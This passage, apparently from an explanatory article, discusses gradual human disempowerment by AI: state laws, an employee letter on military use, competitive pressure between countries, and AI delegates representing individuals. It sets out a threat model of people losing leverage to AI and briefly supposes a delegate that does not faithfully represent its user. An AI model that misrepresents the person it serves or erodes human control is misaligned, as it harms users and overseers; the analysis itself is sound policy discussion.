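State laws have a similar gap. California's law on the most advanced AI models took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both deal mainly with catastrophic risks and reporting serious incidents, and they aren't designed to keep people in jobs or public office. Some laws do protect human roles. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. But that October, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

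In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies not to let the American military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. This kind of pressure has influence because the companies still need their engineers, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will make it ineffective. Within days of the letter, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept those limits.

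### Resistance and competition

A country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose two countries start with equal incomes, and the one that keeps people in charge grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 6%. After 20 years, the first is about 49% richer than it was, but its income is less than half the second's. *What failure looks like* predicts that countries that slow AI down will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues add that the world's strongest economies might then be those whose citizens have the least power.

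Many small countries live safely beside much richer ones, so falling behind isn't always fatal. A large market also lets a country or bloc set conditions for foreign companies, as the European Union did with its privacy rules. Rivals can also agree on limits. Nearly every country has accepted a ban on biological weapons, although the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. A ban on giving AI too much authority would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to find out whether an official had made a decision or merely signed it.

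The American government doesn't currently want such limits. Trump told reporters in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". That month the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, which may help in an emergency but doesn't stop either country from replacing its officials, soldiers or workers with AI.

### What cheap AI could do for individuals

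AI might also make ordinary people more powerful. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could use a chatbot to find the clause that makes a charge unlawful. Her landlord may use AI too, but if he already had a good lawyer, she gains more from it than he does. A small business could handle paperwork that once required a department, and voters could ask an AI how a 900-page bill would affect their town.

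Kulveit and colleagues take this possibility seriously and suggest AI delegates, systems that would represent a person's interests and could keep up with other AI systems. A delegate might negotiate wages, answer a public consultation or challenge an official's decision at any hour. It would have to represent what its user actually wants, so one supplied by the company on the other side of a negotiation would be a poor choice. The user would also need some way to tell if the delegate wasn't representing them faithfully.

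People with more money could also buy better AI delegates or run more of them. If a property developer can send a planning office 10,000 well-argued letters, a resident's one good letter may not count for much. The office could limit each person to one submission, but only if it can check that each sender is a person and it still cares what people think.

Good advice can't replace leverage either. A delegate could tell a union exactly when a strike would do the most damage and draft its demands perfectly, but an employer that no longer needs the workers can ignore those demands.
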